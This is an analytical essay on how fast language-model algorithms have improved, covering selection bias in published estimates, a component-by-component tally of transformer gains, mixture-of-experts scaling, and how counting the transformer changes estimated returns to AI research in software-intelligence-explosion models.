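Suppose algorithms improve by one doubling a year, and an analyst sees the data and the losses but not the quality of the algorithms. Within each year, 4 more doublings of data yield only 2 more doublings of effective data, so data seems half as useful as it is. From one year to the next, real data rises by 2 doublings and effective data by 3. The analyst attributes only 1 of those 3 doublings to the extra data and the other 2 to time. Because a doubling of data seems to add only half a doubling of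 effective data, the analyst converts those 2 into 4 doublings of algorithmic progress a year, four times the true rate.

If the better laboratory instead uses more data, the error reverses. Swapping the two data figures in each year makes data seem 1.5 times as useful as it is. The growth in data then appears to explain the whole improvement, so measured algorithmic progress is zero.

Either pattern is plausible. Whitfill points out that firms with the best algorithms may also have the best data pipelines, but a firm already ahead has less reason to scale up. He simulated the effect using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, setting true progress at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and algorithm quality lowered the estimate to 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 raised it to 93%. He warns against taking these magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on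 how much laboratories differ.

Whitfill estimates the size of the real bias by comparing values of β. Controlled experiments, in which developers can't choose budgets to suit their algorithms, give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β, he estimates as a first pass that Ho and colleagues overstate it by a factor of about nine. He adds that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

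Dividing the growth rate by nine has drastic consequences. An 8.4-month doubling time becomes more than six years, and the 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023 shrinks to about threefold, because 22,000^(1/9) ≈ 3. That is less than the 7.9× that Gundlach and colleagues measured between an LSTM and a modern transformer in small runs. (They describe the correction as reducing progress by about an order of magnitude. Applied to the total, this would leave 2,200×, which is a very different claim.)

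The ninefold figure is also hard to reconcile with Whitfill's own model, because the same selection that lowers β also inflates β_year. If the true β is 0.37 and selection explains the whole gap, the corrected value is

β_year = 0.036 − (0.37 − 0.04) × s

where s is the yearly growth in the logarithm of dataset size. This turns negative once datasets grow by more than about 12% a year, and they grew far faster. Algorithms would then have become worse over the decade, so something other than selection must explain much of the gap.

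One likely cause of the gap is that the model leaves out irreducible loss. If nine-tenths of a loss term can't be removed, an exponent of 0.37 on the rest looks like 0.037 on the whole. β_year shrinks in the same proportion, so the rate, which is the ratio of the two, stays about right. Ho and colleagues doubt this explanation because adding an irreducible term barely changed their exponents, but their data couldn't determine that term precisely. They prefer to explain the gap by the range of compute in their dataset, over which different exponents are hard to tell apart.

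Selection could still affect the comparison of progress before and after 2017. In the example where the better laboratory uses less data, measured progress is 4 doublings a year when data grows by 2 doublings a year, but 3 when data grows by 1. If developers began scaling up faster around 2018, algorithmic progress would seem to speed up even if the rate of invention stayed constant.

### Which changes the record can tell apart

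The historical data make some extreme changes unlikely. If the doubling time had fallen permanently from 12 months to 3, efficiency would have grown 16-fold a year, and this would probably have been visible at the 2018 and 2019 cutoffs. A moderate change, such as from 12 months to 8, is well within the uncertainty, as is a one-time tenfold jump with no change in the growth rate.

Measured progress did not visibly slow after 2018, which is slight evidence against a one-time jump alone, although the fixed-performance comparisons slightly favour that explanation. A gain that grows with compute fits both results, because it would sustain measured progress while budgets rise and contribute little when performance is held fixed. The small improvement from using separate exponents for transformers also supports such a gain. This is perhaps the best reading of the record, but its support comes mainly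 from the training experiments, and the published models would look much the same if growth had become moderately faster.

Including more published models would narrow the intervals but wouldn't reduce the bias from developers' choices. Whitfill suggests using experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or natural events that change compute budgets without affecting the quality of the algorithms. A delay in chip deliveries to only some laboratories might be such an event.

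## What has been gained since 2017, and against which baseline

If the transformer made algorithmic progress faster, researchers should have found many further improvements to it. At the 8-month doubling time that Ho and colleagues estimate, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled nine times from 2017 to 2023, a 512× gain. Gundlach and colleagues looked for these gains by swapping the parts of a modern transformer one at a time, and every gain they measured was below 2×.

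### The parts that developers changed

The test model had 3.6 million parameters. The table shows how much less compute each newer part needed to reach a loss of 5.3:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer instead of SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position signals | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
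| RMSNorm, a simpler normalization formula, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The optimizer hardly counts as a gain since 2017, because the original transformer already used Adam, and Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference between Adam and AdamW. Multiplying the separate gains from the other five changes gives about 3.5×, but together they gave only 1.33×. Similarly, the whole path from LSTM to modern transformer gave 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains is 21.7×.

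The 1.33× estimate comes from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs gives 2.7× for the later changes and 5.9× for the whole path. Spread over six years, 1.33× is 5% a year and 2.7× is 18% a year. Both rates are far below the 2.8× a year that an 8-month doubling time implies.

Measuring these parts only by the operations they save probably undervalues some of them. Gundlach and colleagues note that RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules save little compute but make training more stable. Stability matters most in very large runs, where a failure is expensive, and tests on a model with 3.6 million parameters can't show that benefit.

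### Correcting the split between parameters and data

Developers also changed how they divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended spending most of any extra compute on a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and training tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. Under the Chinchilla rule of 2022, parameters and tokens grow at similar rates, as C^0.45 and C^0.55.

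At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the older rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The newer one gives about 5.8 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula puts the reducible loss at 0.53 for the first model and 0.43 for the second. With Chinchilla's scaling exponent of 0.154, that difference is worth

(0.526/0.431)^(1/0.154) ≈ 3.7

Ho and colleagues earlier calculated a gain of 2–4× for frontier models. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 2.6× at 10^16 operations, almost no gain at 10^19, and 18× at 10^24. The two rules nearly agree around 10^19, so small experiments at that scale would have given developers little reason to doubt the older rule.

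Later researchers traced the mistake to Kaplan and colleagues' small models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings, and a fixed warmup period at the start of training. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how many developers followed the older rule. The rule also dates from 2020, so part of this gain may just correct a mistake that developers weren't yet making in 2017.

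### What the total leaves for later research

For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total gain over an LSTM as

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The 352× gain comes from switching from the LSTM to a transformer that follows the older splitting rule, and the 3.7× gain comes from correcting the split. On a logarithmic scale, the switch accounts for 72% of the total gain, the corrected split for 16% and everything else for 12%. If no developer ever followed the older rule, the 3.7× is also part of the gain from the architecture, and the switch accounts for about 1,300×.

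The last factor, 2.6×, is roughly the 1.33× from the later parts multiplied by 2× for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the 2× from earlier studies and didn't test it.

A gain of 2.6× in six years is 17% a year, or a doubling every 4.3 years. Adding the corrected split raises the gain to 9.6×, which is 46% a year, or a doubling every 22 months. On this evidence, researchers did not improve the transformer especially fast. But we can't say that they improved it more slowly than they had improved LSTMs, because nobody has made a similar tally for the years before 2017.

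The list is also incomplete, since it stops in 2023 and leaves out tokenizers and data. Gundlach and colleagues cite gains of 1.68× from tokenizers and up to 3× from data, but consider both figures highly uncertain. If both are right, the gain since the switch rises to about 48×, or 1.9× a year.

### Does the tally explain 22,000×?

Gundlach and colleagues note that Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000× is 6.5 times their own 3,360×. They suggest that data, tokenizers, many smaller inventions or an error in the LSTM's scaling exponent could explain the difference.

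Gundlach and colleagues measure the 22,000× gain from 2012, which gives 2.5× a year. Ho and colleagues start from 2014, which gives 3.0× a year and is a better fit with Ho and colleagues' 8-month doubling time.

A bigger problem is the period the tally covers. Gundlach and colleagues say their LSTM design was available in 2012, and they spread the 3,360× gain over eleven years, or 2.1× a year. But most of the design's settings come from a 2017 tuning study, so the baseline is better than what a team would have had in 2012. If the tally really starts in 2017, the gain is 3.9× a year, and the total should be compared with the 512× that an 8-month doubling time gives for those six years. The tally then exceeds the estimated progress instead of falling short of it, by about the same factor of 6.5.

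The close match between the two totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right. The finding that most of the gain depends on large compute budgets is more reliable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that total algorithmic progress at 10^16 operations is only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from a decade of better hardware under Moore's law.

### One series of models, three growth rates

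The same data can show fast growth or none, depending on the baseline. The series of mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% a year against LSTMs but 0% against dense transformers (those that use all their parameters for every token), because its advantage over dense transformers stays at 2×.

A third baseline, the transformer with the older splitting rule, gives a rate that changes over time. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year and reach 1.3 × 10^22 in 2023, the formula for the corrected split gives the following:

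| Reference algorithm | Yearly growth in the measured gain | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | about 63% | How much would a developer lose by still using the methods of 2017? |
| Transformer with the older split | about 10% in 2019, 50% in 2023 | How much does correcting the split save as budgets grow? |
| Dense transformer with the corrected split | 0% | Are researchers still finding better methods? |

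All of these rates are correct. The first is useful to a historian who wants to know how large the transformer's gain was in 2023. A forecaster who wants to know how much progress research will produce next year needs a recent baseline, because gains over an old one keep growing as long as budgets do, even if researchers invent nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that exponential growth against a fixed old algorithm doesn't guarantee any progress relative to current models.

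One compromise is to compare each new method with the best existing one, at the budgets of the year developers adopt it, and then multiply the gains. The transformer's gain would be 77×, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate for 2017 budgets. The corrected split would add a factor of about 2.5, its value at 2022 budgets, and the other changes would add a factor of 2.6, for a total of roughly 500×. The remaining factor of about seven in the 3,360× comes from using the same methods with more compute.

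### Better data or better models

Loss is a poor measure of improvements in data, because every dataset has its own irreducible loss. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning allow a fairer comparison. Experiments published in September 2026 combined public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years, using up to 10^19 operations for training, and compared the results on ten relatively easy tests. At 10^19 operations, better data gave a 12× gain and better recipes gave 3.7×.

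Both the oldest recipe (GPT-2's) and the newest are transformers, so neither figure includes the switch from LSTMs. The two gains also overlap. Their product is 44×, but changing data and recipe together improved efficiency by about 57% a year, or 15× over six years. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 18 months, less than half as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate. The tests were noisy and the budgets small, but this is one of the few direct measurements of progress within the transformer era at a fixed budget.

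The gain from data might shrink in larger runs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that removing low-quality text helps at small compute budgets but that a developer with enough compute does best without filtering. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study at 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which the newest dataset gave a claimed 10× gain, while most older web datasets were within 3× of one another.

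Epoch AI also argues that data explains most of the measured progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so progress of 10× a year would make the later model a million times as efficient. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. But in the same period, developers moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do well.

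Some of this saving comes from how compute is counted. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3% as much compute to train. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so the measured gain is very large. But distillation can't produce the first model at a new level of capability, because someone must already have trained the larger one.

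### An estimate of less than 10× since 2018

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at probably less than 10×, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and the corrected split of training compute between model size and data. The estimate allows 2–3× for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5× for the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2× for improvements they left out.

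It also excludes four kinds of progress:

- methods that make long texts practical, mainly by reducing the memory they need
- work that fits training to particular hardware
- better data
- changes that don't fit on a scale of efficiency, such as training models to reason or to handle images

The hardware work may never stop, but the essay argues that the gains from it can't grow exponentially, because chips can't run at more than 100% of their capacity.

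As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. The essay's suggested breakdown is 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from hardware-specific work and 8× from better data.

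Only the 5× and the 8× reduce the number of operations. Together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year. The 5× alone gives 26% a year, close to the 24% a year that better recipes gave in the training runs of September 2026. The agreement is encouraging, but the essay's split is a guess chosen to multiply to 600×, and its author claims no expertise in the subject. Many of the essay's figures also come from Gundlach and colleagues, so the 10× ceiling isn't an independent estimate.

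### Mixture-of-experts may be worth much more than 2×

The 2× for mixture-of-experts may be the weakest number in the tally. In this design, many smaller networks called experts replace each feedforward layer of a transformer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without using more operations per token.

Two teams found gains that are much larger than 2× and grow with compute. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. According to their fitted curves, a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 operations matches a dense transformer trained with 20 times as many, and the gain exceeds 40× beyond 10^25 operations.

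An earlier study had concluded that dense models would outperform mixture-of-experts models at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues explain that the study had kept the amount of training data fixed, which left large models of both kinds badly undertrained. They improved results further by splitting each expert into smaller ones.

However, their extrapolation to 10^25 deserves little weight, because it goes far beyond the runs they fitted and their irreducible loss of 0.47 is much lower than the 1.7 to 2.0 that other studies found for web text.

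Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 operations for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test the prediction, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which it used 0.855 billion per token, and compared it with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute, which is much better evidence than a fitted curve alone.

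In both studies the gain grows slowly with compute. A rise from 20× to 40× between 10^20 and 10^25 operations corresponds to k ≈ 0.06, and the formula of Tian and colleagues implies k ≈ 0.10, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the switch from LSTM to transformer. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the two gains grow by about 9% and 15% a year. Most of the benefit is therefore a one-time gain. This fits with *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), which analyzes theoretically when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents.

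Replacing the 2× in the tally with 7× would raise the combined gain from everything after the architecture switch and the corrected split from 2.6× to about 9×, and replacing it with 20× would raise it to about 26×. The better designs came after 2023, so these gains are spread over roughly eight years, or 32% and 50% a year. Both rates are real progress, but slower than doubling every 8 months. They also count only operations. A mixture-of-experts model needs much more memory than a dense model that uses the same number of operations per token, so a developer's saving in money is smaller than the saving in operations.

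It is also doubtful how much of the gain from mixture-of-experts is due to the transformer. Krajewski and colleagues recount that the first mixture-of-experts language model, in 2017, placed its experts between LSTM layers, so researchers who had kept working on recurrent networks could probably have developed the idea too.

### Why other estimates are much faster

Some recent estimates, most of them based on test scores instead of loss, put software progress at several times the rate in any of these tallies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a scale built from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. Each model gets a number for capability and each test gets a number for difficulty, and a model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Researchers can then estimate how much less compute later models need to reach the same capability.

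Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, made a catch-up estimate in 2025. He chose fixed levels of capability and measured how fast the training compute of the models that reached them fell. Epoch AI collects these estimates alongside its own best guess:

| Measure | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of published models (Ho and colleagues) | 3× | 1.5–64× |
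| Capability scale, main method | 6× | 2–50× |
| Capability scale, simple regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Capability scale, direct comparison of models | 10× | 2–400× |
| Catch-up to fixed capability (Scher) | 16× median, 20× overall guess | 2–200× |
| Best guess, including training after pretraining | 10× | 2–50× |

The estimates aren't independent, because Anson Ho worked on the first four and made the best guess in the last row. The catch-up figures are often based on a few models. Whitfill's objection about differences between laboratories applies to all these methods.

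Even so, test scores reflect real gains that loss does not. The loss in these tallies covers only pretraining, the long first stage of training on ordinary text. Developers then train many recent models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can greatly improve their answers without making them better at predicting the next word of a web page, so a tally based on loss leaves out this gain.

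Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the change to reasoning models improved performance about as much as a 10× increase in pretraining compute would. This figure leaves out the much larger amount of compute that reasoning models use to answer each question. The estimated gain is larger than the 2.6× that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to all the later changes to the transformer up to 2023, apart from the corrected split. But test scores can also exaggerate progress, because developers can train models on material that closely resembles the tests.

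Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also gave a fast estimate in 2025, guessing that efficiency was improving about 4× a year, up from the 1.68× his team had published in 2020. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements, most around 1.2×, some around 2× and a few around 10×. Eight 1.2× improvements in a year would be enough for 4×. Companies don't publish all their improvements, so a tally of public inventions could miss many.

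The essay from February 2026 objects that Amodei's rate implies a total gain of at least 3,000× over seven years of work on transformers, and suggests that he counts some progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed. It buys more chips, problems in connecting them lower this to 40%, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers may record a 1.5× improvement, but an outside observer would see only that the company had bought more compute. Amodei mentions efficiency and hardware as things the older figure left out, so his 4× probably covers more than savings in operations. His guess still deserves some weight because he can see results that outside researchers can't.

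The best argument for fast progress comes from comparing models trained with similar amounts of compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that this implies progress of 2–5× a year. Both models are transformers, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor growth in compute can explain the difference. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities kept improving over a recent year in which training compute grew little.

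Much of this progress probably comes from better data, distillation and post-training. If progress did become faster, these are more likely to be the direct causes than the transformer, though it may still have contributed indirectly. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning on reasoning problems seems to work poorly below a certain scale, because a model has to solve some problems before a developer can reward it for doing so. The transformer may have helped models reach that scale sooner by making large training runs worthwhile.

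## How the attribution changes estimated returns to research

Estimating what extra research would bring requires knowing how fast research effort grew, as well as the rate of progress. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, each doubling of effort produced about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. If effort grew fivefold every year, each doubling produced only about 0.7. The transformer is part of the efficiency gain in this calculation, so the way an analyst counts it changes the estimated return, in some cases from above the threshold for software-only acceleration to below it.

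### The research production model

Most estimates use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. With A as software efficiency and E as research effort,

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

E may be the number of researchers, the papers they publish, or a mix of staff and computing budget. The constant θ sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ sets how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the pace if λ = 1, but raises it by only 52% if λ = 0.6, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. If β = 0.5, the same effort produces 29% slower growth once A has doubled.

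The returns parameter r combines the two exponents. When A doubles, growth falls by a factor of 2^β, and effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to restore it. One doubling of A therefore takes β/λ doublings of effort, so one doubling of effort supports r = λ/β doublings of A. (When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so it makes no difference which of them we double.)

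To see why r = 1 is the threshold, suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computing hardware, c. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through this case. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E = cA. Substituting this into the model gives

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the last. Taken literally, this means infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. With λ = 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, so the growth rate gradually falls toward zero.

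The substitution E = cA fits best when A measures how efficiently a finished model runs. The transformer estimates measure training efficiency, which affects the number of AI researchers less directly. For training efficiency, the threshold of 1 holds only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute, as Ho and Whitfill point out in a November 2025 essay for Epoch AI.

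### A shortcut for steady growth

Estimating λ and β separately takes a lot of data, but r alone takes very little if progress has been steady. Let g_A and g_E be the yearly growth rates of A and E. (Growth rates from here on are logarithmic, so 1.1 a year means a factor of e^1.1 = 3.) If g_A is constant, A^(−β) · E^λ has to be constant as well, which requires λ · g_E = β · g_A. Therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

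Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (*Estimating Idea Production*, 2024) recommend this shortcut for rough calculations only. It can be very inaccurate when growth hasn't reached a steady rate. For example, if effort stayed constant, A would still improve for a while, so the ratio would be infinite whatever the true value of r.

Dividing the two growth rates gave a poor estimate in one of their own cases, the open-source chess program Stockfish. They followed it from 2013 to 2024 and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so this shortcut gives r ≈ 2.4. Fitting the full model gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is about a third of the shortcut's estimate and below the threshold instead of above it.

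The shortcut probably works so badly for chess because growth there approaches its steady rate slowly. In the model, the gap between current and steady growth closes at a rate of roughly λ · g_E a year. With the fitted λ of 0.39, that rate is 0.09 a year for Stockfish, so halving the gap takes almost eight years. Effort on language models has grown several times faster, so their growth should reach its steady rate much sooner and the shortcut should be less misleading.

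### Estimates for software

Stockfish was the only software for which Erdil and colleagues had a detailed record. For four other fields they had a single average growth rate of efficiency, and they measured effort by the number of authors publishing on the subject:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
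| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

With so little data, the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues began with a 90% range for r of 0.027 to 37.5 and updated it using one observation per field. Epoch AI gives more weight to the chess estimate than to any of these estimates. It also compares them with the whole US economy, for which r seems to be only 0.25 to 0.32.

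Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, using two measures of research effort. One measure, the number of deep learning papers on natural language processing, gave a higher central estimate than those for vision or reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval entirely above 1.

Their other measure combines OpenAI's staff and its spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew at 1.3 a year and staff at 0.85. They weight the two by their shares of the research budget, about 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff, and take 1.1 for the growth of efficiency. The shortcut then gives

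r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The two measures thus fall on different sides of the threshold, and both are incomplete. Papers on language exclude work in other fields that language models later used, such as residual connections, which Ho and Whitfill note came to the transformer from computer vision. The measure based on OpenAI's own staff and compute omits everything the company learned from academic research.

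The OpenAI calculation also uses efficiency and effort figures from different periods. Its efficiency growth of 1.1 corresponds to the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023, so it includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. The effort figures begin five years after the transformer appeared.

Faster progress would raise r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a doubling time of about 6 months, which falls between the doubling times for training efficiency (8 months) and the cost of running a model (about 4 months). Combined with OpenAI's research effort, this gives r ≈ 1.2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a rate of 10× a year would raise existing estimates several-fold. Under the shortcut, that rate only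 about doubles them, to 2.0 in the OpenAI case, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain.

These figures also assume that all research inputs keep growing together. If research compute stopped growing, Ho and Whitfill would divide every estimate by three. But *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used two models to estimate whether labour can replace compute, and got opposite answers.

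### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision estimate, rounded to 1.4, and adjusts it step by step for the case in which AI has automated AI research:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training produces more capable researchers as well as more of them | 2.8 |
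| Techniques applied after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and several of the steps are close to guesses. For example, the doubling in the second row is a compromise between 1.7, from small machine learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity.

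The transformer matters most for the step that lowers r from 3 to 1.7. Forethought argues that researchers may have been picking easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't do if hardware stopped growing. It estimates this effect from two doubling times for image recognition, 9 months from a statistical fit to many models and 16 months at a fixed level of performance. Multiplying r by 9/16 lowers it by 44%.

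Forethought's later essay gives doubling times for language models of 7 months with rising budgets and 13 months with a fixed budget, which imply almost the same correction. But most of the progress at the fixed budget came from the switch to the transformer, so a period without such a switch would need a much larger correction.

None of these estimates separates the transformer's contribution from the rest of algorithmic progress. An analyst could leave it in a long average, treat it as an outside shock and remove it, let the model's parameters change in 2017, or count only the gains available at a fixed compute budget.

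### Leaving the transformer in a long average

The transformer came out of research, which is a good reason to count it as a return on research effort. If research occasionally produces large discoveries, excluding the largest one from the estimate makes research look less productive than it is.

A simple simulation shows the size of this bias. Suppose ordinary work doubles efficiency every year, and each year also has a 10% chance of a tenfold jump. The long-run average is 1.33 doublings a year. An analyst who studies many nine-year periods and deletes the largest jump from each will get 1.11 on average, which is 17% too low, even though 39% of the periods contain no jump to delete.

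The chess study is a useful precedent. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues kept the jump in their data and fitted a random process that allows for sudden gains. They tested the model by fitting it to the first 80% of the data and predicting the rest, and they made sure the jump fell in the first part. A model fitted only to the years before 2020 would have given such a jump a probability close to zero.

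This approach is limited because one event is very weak evidence of how often such events occur. If inventions as large as the transformer arrive at random, seeing one in nine years is compatible with a true average of 0.05 to 4.7 per nine years (a 90% interval). If each gives a 7.2× gain, other progress continues at the measured rate and effort grows at OpenAI's 1.15 a year, r could be between 0.79 and 1.68. Deleting the transformer gives 0.78, just below that range, so deleting it amounts to assuming that nothing like it will ever happen again.

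People study progress in language models because language models worked so well. A field that searched for nine years without finding an advance comparable to the transformer would be less likely to become a case study, so the average return across studied fields is probably higher than the return to research in general.

### Removing it as an outside shock

Whether to remove the transformer's gain from the efficiency figure depends on whose effort the analyst counts. Google researchers invented the transformer while working on translation, and OpenAI's staff between 2022 and 2025 had nothing to do with it. If the efficiency figure includes the transformer's gain but the effort figure leaves out the people who invented it, removing the gain makes the two figures cover the same research. Removal seems clearly right for Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI calculation, unless the company's researchers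 found something comparable after 2022.

It is much less clear for a measure based on papers, which at least partly covers the community that produced the transformer. With such a measure, an analyst who removes the transformer's gain should also remove the work behind it, including failed attempts at other architectures, but nobody knows how much work that was.

When measured research effort leaves out a source of ideas, it may be better to add that source than to remove the transformer from measured progress. Ho and Whitfill expect staff and compute to grow more slowly in academia than in AI companies, so adding academia would lower g_E and raise r. Removing the transformer instead lowers g_A and r. Both corrections account for much of the progress coming from outside the companies, so an analyst who makes only one can raise or lower r by choosing which.

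### Letting θ or β change in 2017

The transformer may instead have changed what later research could achieve. Recurrent networks train slowly, so the switch could have let researchers test more ideas in the same time, which would raise θ. Attention may also have opened up a larger supply of possible improvements, so that the difficulty of finding new ones rose more slowly, which would lower β.

Changing θ affects neither r, which equals λ/β, nor steady growth, which equals r · g_E. If θ doubles and β is 0.5, growth doubles at first and then falls back to its old rate, leaving A about 4 times higher than it would have been. An analyst who estimated r during the fast years by dividing the growth rate of A by that of effort would get too high a value. A fall in β from 0.5 to 0.4, however, permanently raises r by 25%. In this model, growth can therefore rise permanently only if β falls, λ rises,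 or effort grows faster.

Estimating r separately before and after 2017 would show such a change, but the available data are far from sufficient. Because the model has three unknown parameters, Erdil and colleagues calculate that fitting it requires known values of A for at least four dates, and more if the measurements are noisy. Each period would need that many. The published language models provide only a noisy estimate of the average growth rate, and for the non-transformers alone, even the sign of that rate is uncertain.

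When efficiency and effort both grow steadily, a regression can recover r but can't estimate λ and β separately, so more data would help less than one might expect. In the US productivity data, the two series are so closely correlated that 67 years contain about as much information on λ and β individually as three independent years would.

The transformer probably also drew researchers and money into language modelling, so part of the growth in effort after 2017 was a result of progress rather than a cause of it. Erdil and colleagues worried about the same problem in chess and couldn't find a way to correct for it.

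### Counting only the gains at a fixed budget

If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, part of the measured progress required more compute but no further research. Epoch AI argues that existing estimates overstate the returns to research (r) because they credit these gains to researchers. It knows of no model of software-only acceleration that explicitly includes growth in training compute as a source of software progress.

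Measuring A at one fixed budget avoids this. It also suits the question, since software-only acceleration by definition happens without more hardware.

An analyst has to choose a compute budget at which to measure progress, and a small one is hard to defend. Researchers in 2022 were trying to improve models of 10^22 operations or more. Measuring their output at 10^16 counts all of their effort but leaves out most of what they were aiming for. A method that improves large models tenfold and does nothing for tiny ones is still a product of research, even though someone had to buy the hardware to benefit from it.

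Measuring progress at a large fixed compute budget has the opposite problem. It credits the transformer in 2017 with an advantage that no developer could use for years, and most of the total then comes from the switch to the transformer. The result measures how much existing inventions help at today's budgets, but it is a poor measure of how often researchers come up with new ones.

### How far each choice moves r

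The shortcut estimates returns to research, r, as g_A/g_E, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. A 22,000× gain in efficiency over nine years gives g_A = ln(22,000)/9 = 1.11 a year. Excluding the transformer's 7.2× lowers g_A to ln(22,000/7.2)/9 = 0.89, a 20% drop. The estimate of r also falls by 20%, regardless of how fast effort grew.

The table does the same for other choices. The last two columns show r for two rates of effort growth, OpenAI's 1.15 a year and the 0.64 a year that Erdil and colleagues' figures imply for growth in the number of authors writing about computer vision with deep learning.

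| What counts as progress | Growth of A per year | Change in r | r if effort grows at 1.15 | r if effort grows at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything: 22,000× in 9 years | 1.11 | none | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Transformer removed, worth 7.2× | 0.89 | −20% | 0.78 | 1.39 |
| Transformer removed, worth 46× | 0.69 | −38% | 0.60 | 1.07 |
| Fixed budget of 1.3 × 10^22: 3,360× in 11 years | 0.74 | −34% | 0.64 | 1.15 |
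| Small budgets: about 76× in 11 years | 0.39 | −65% | 0.34 | 0.62 |
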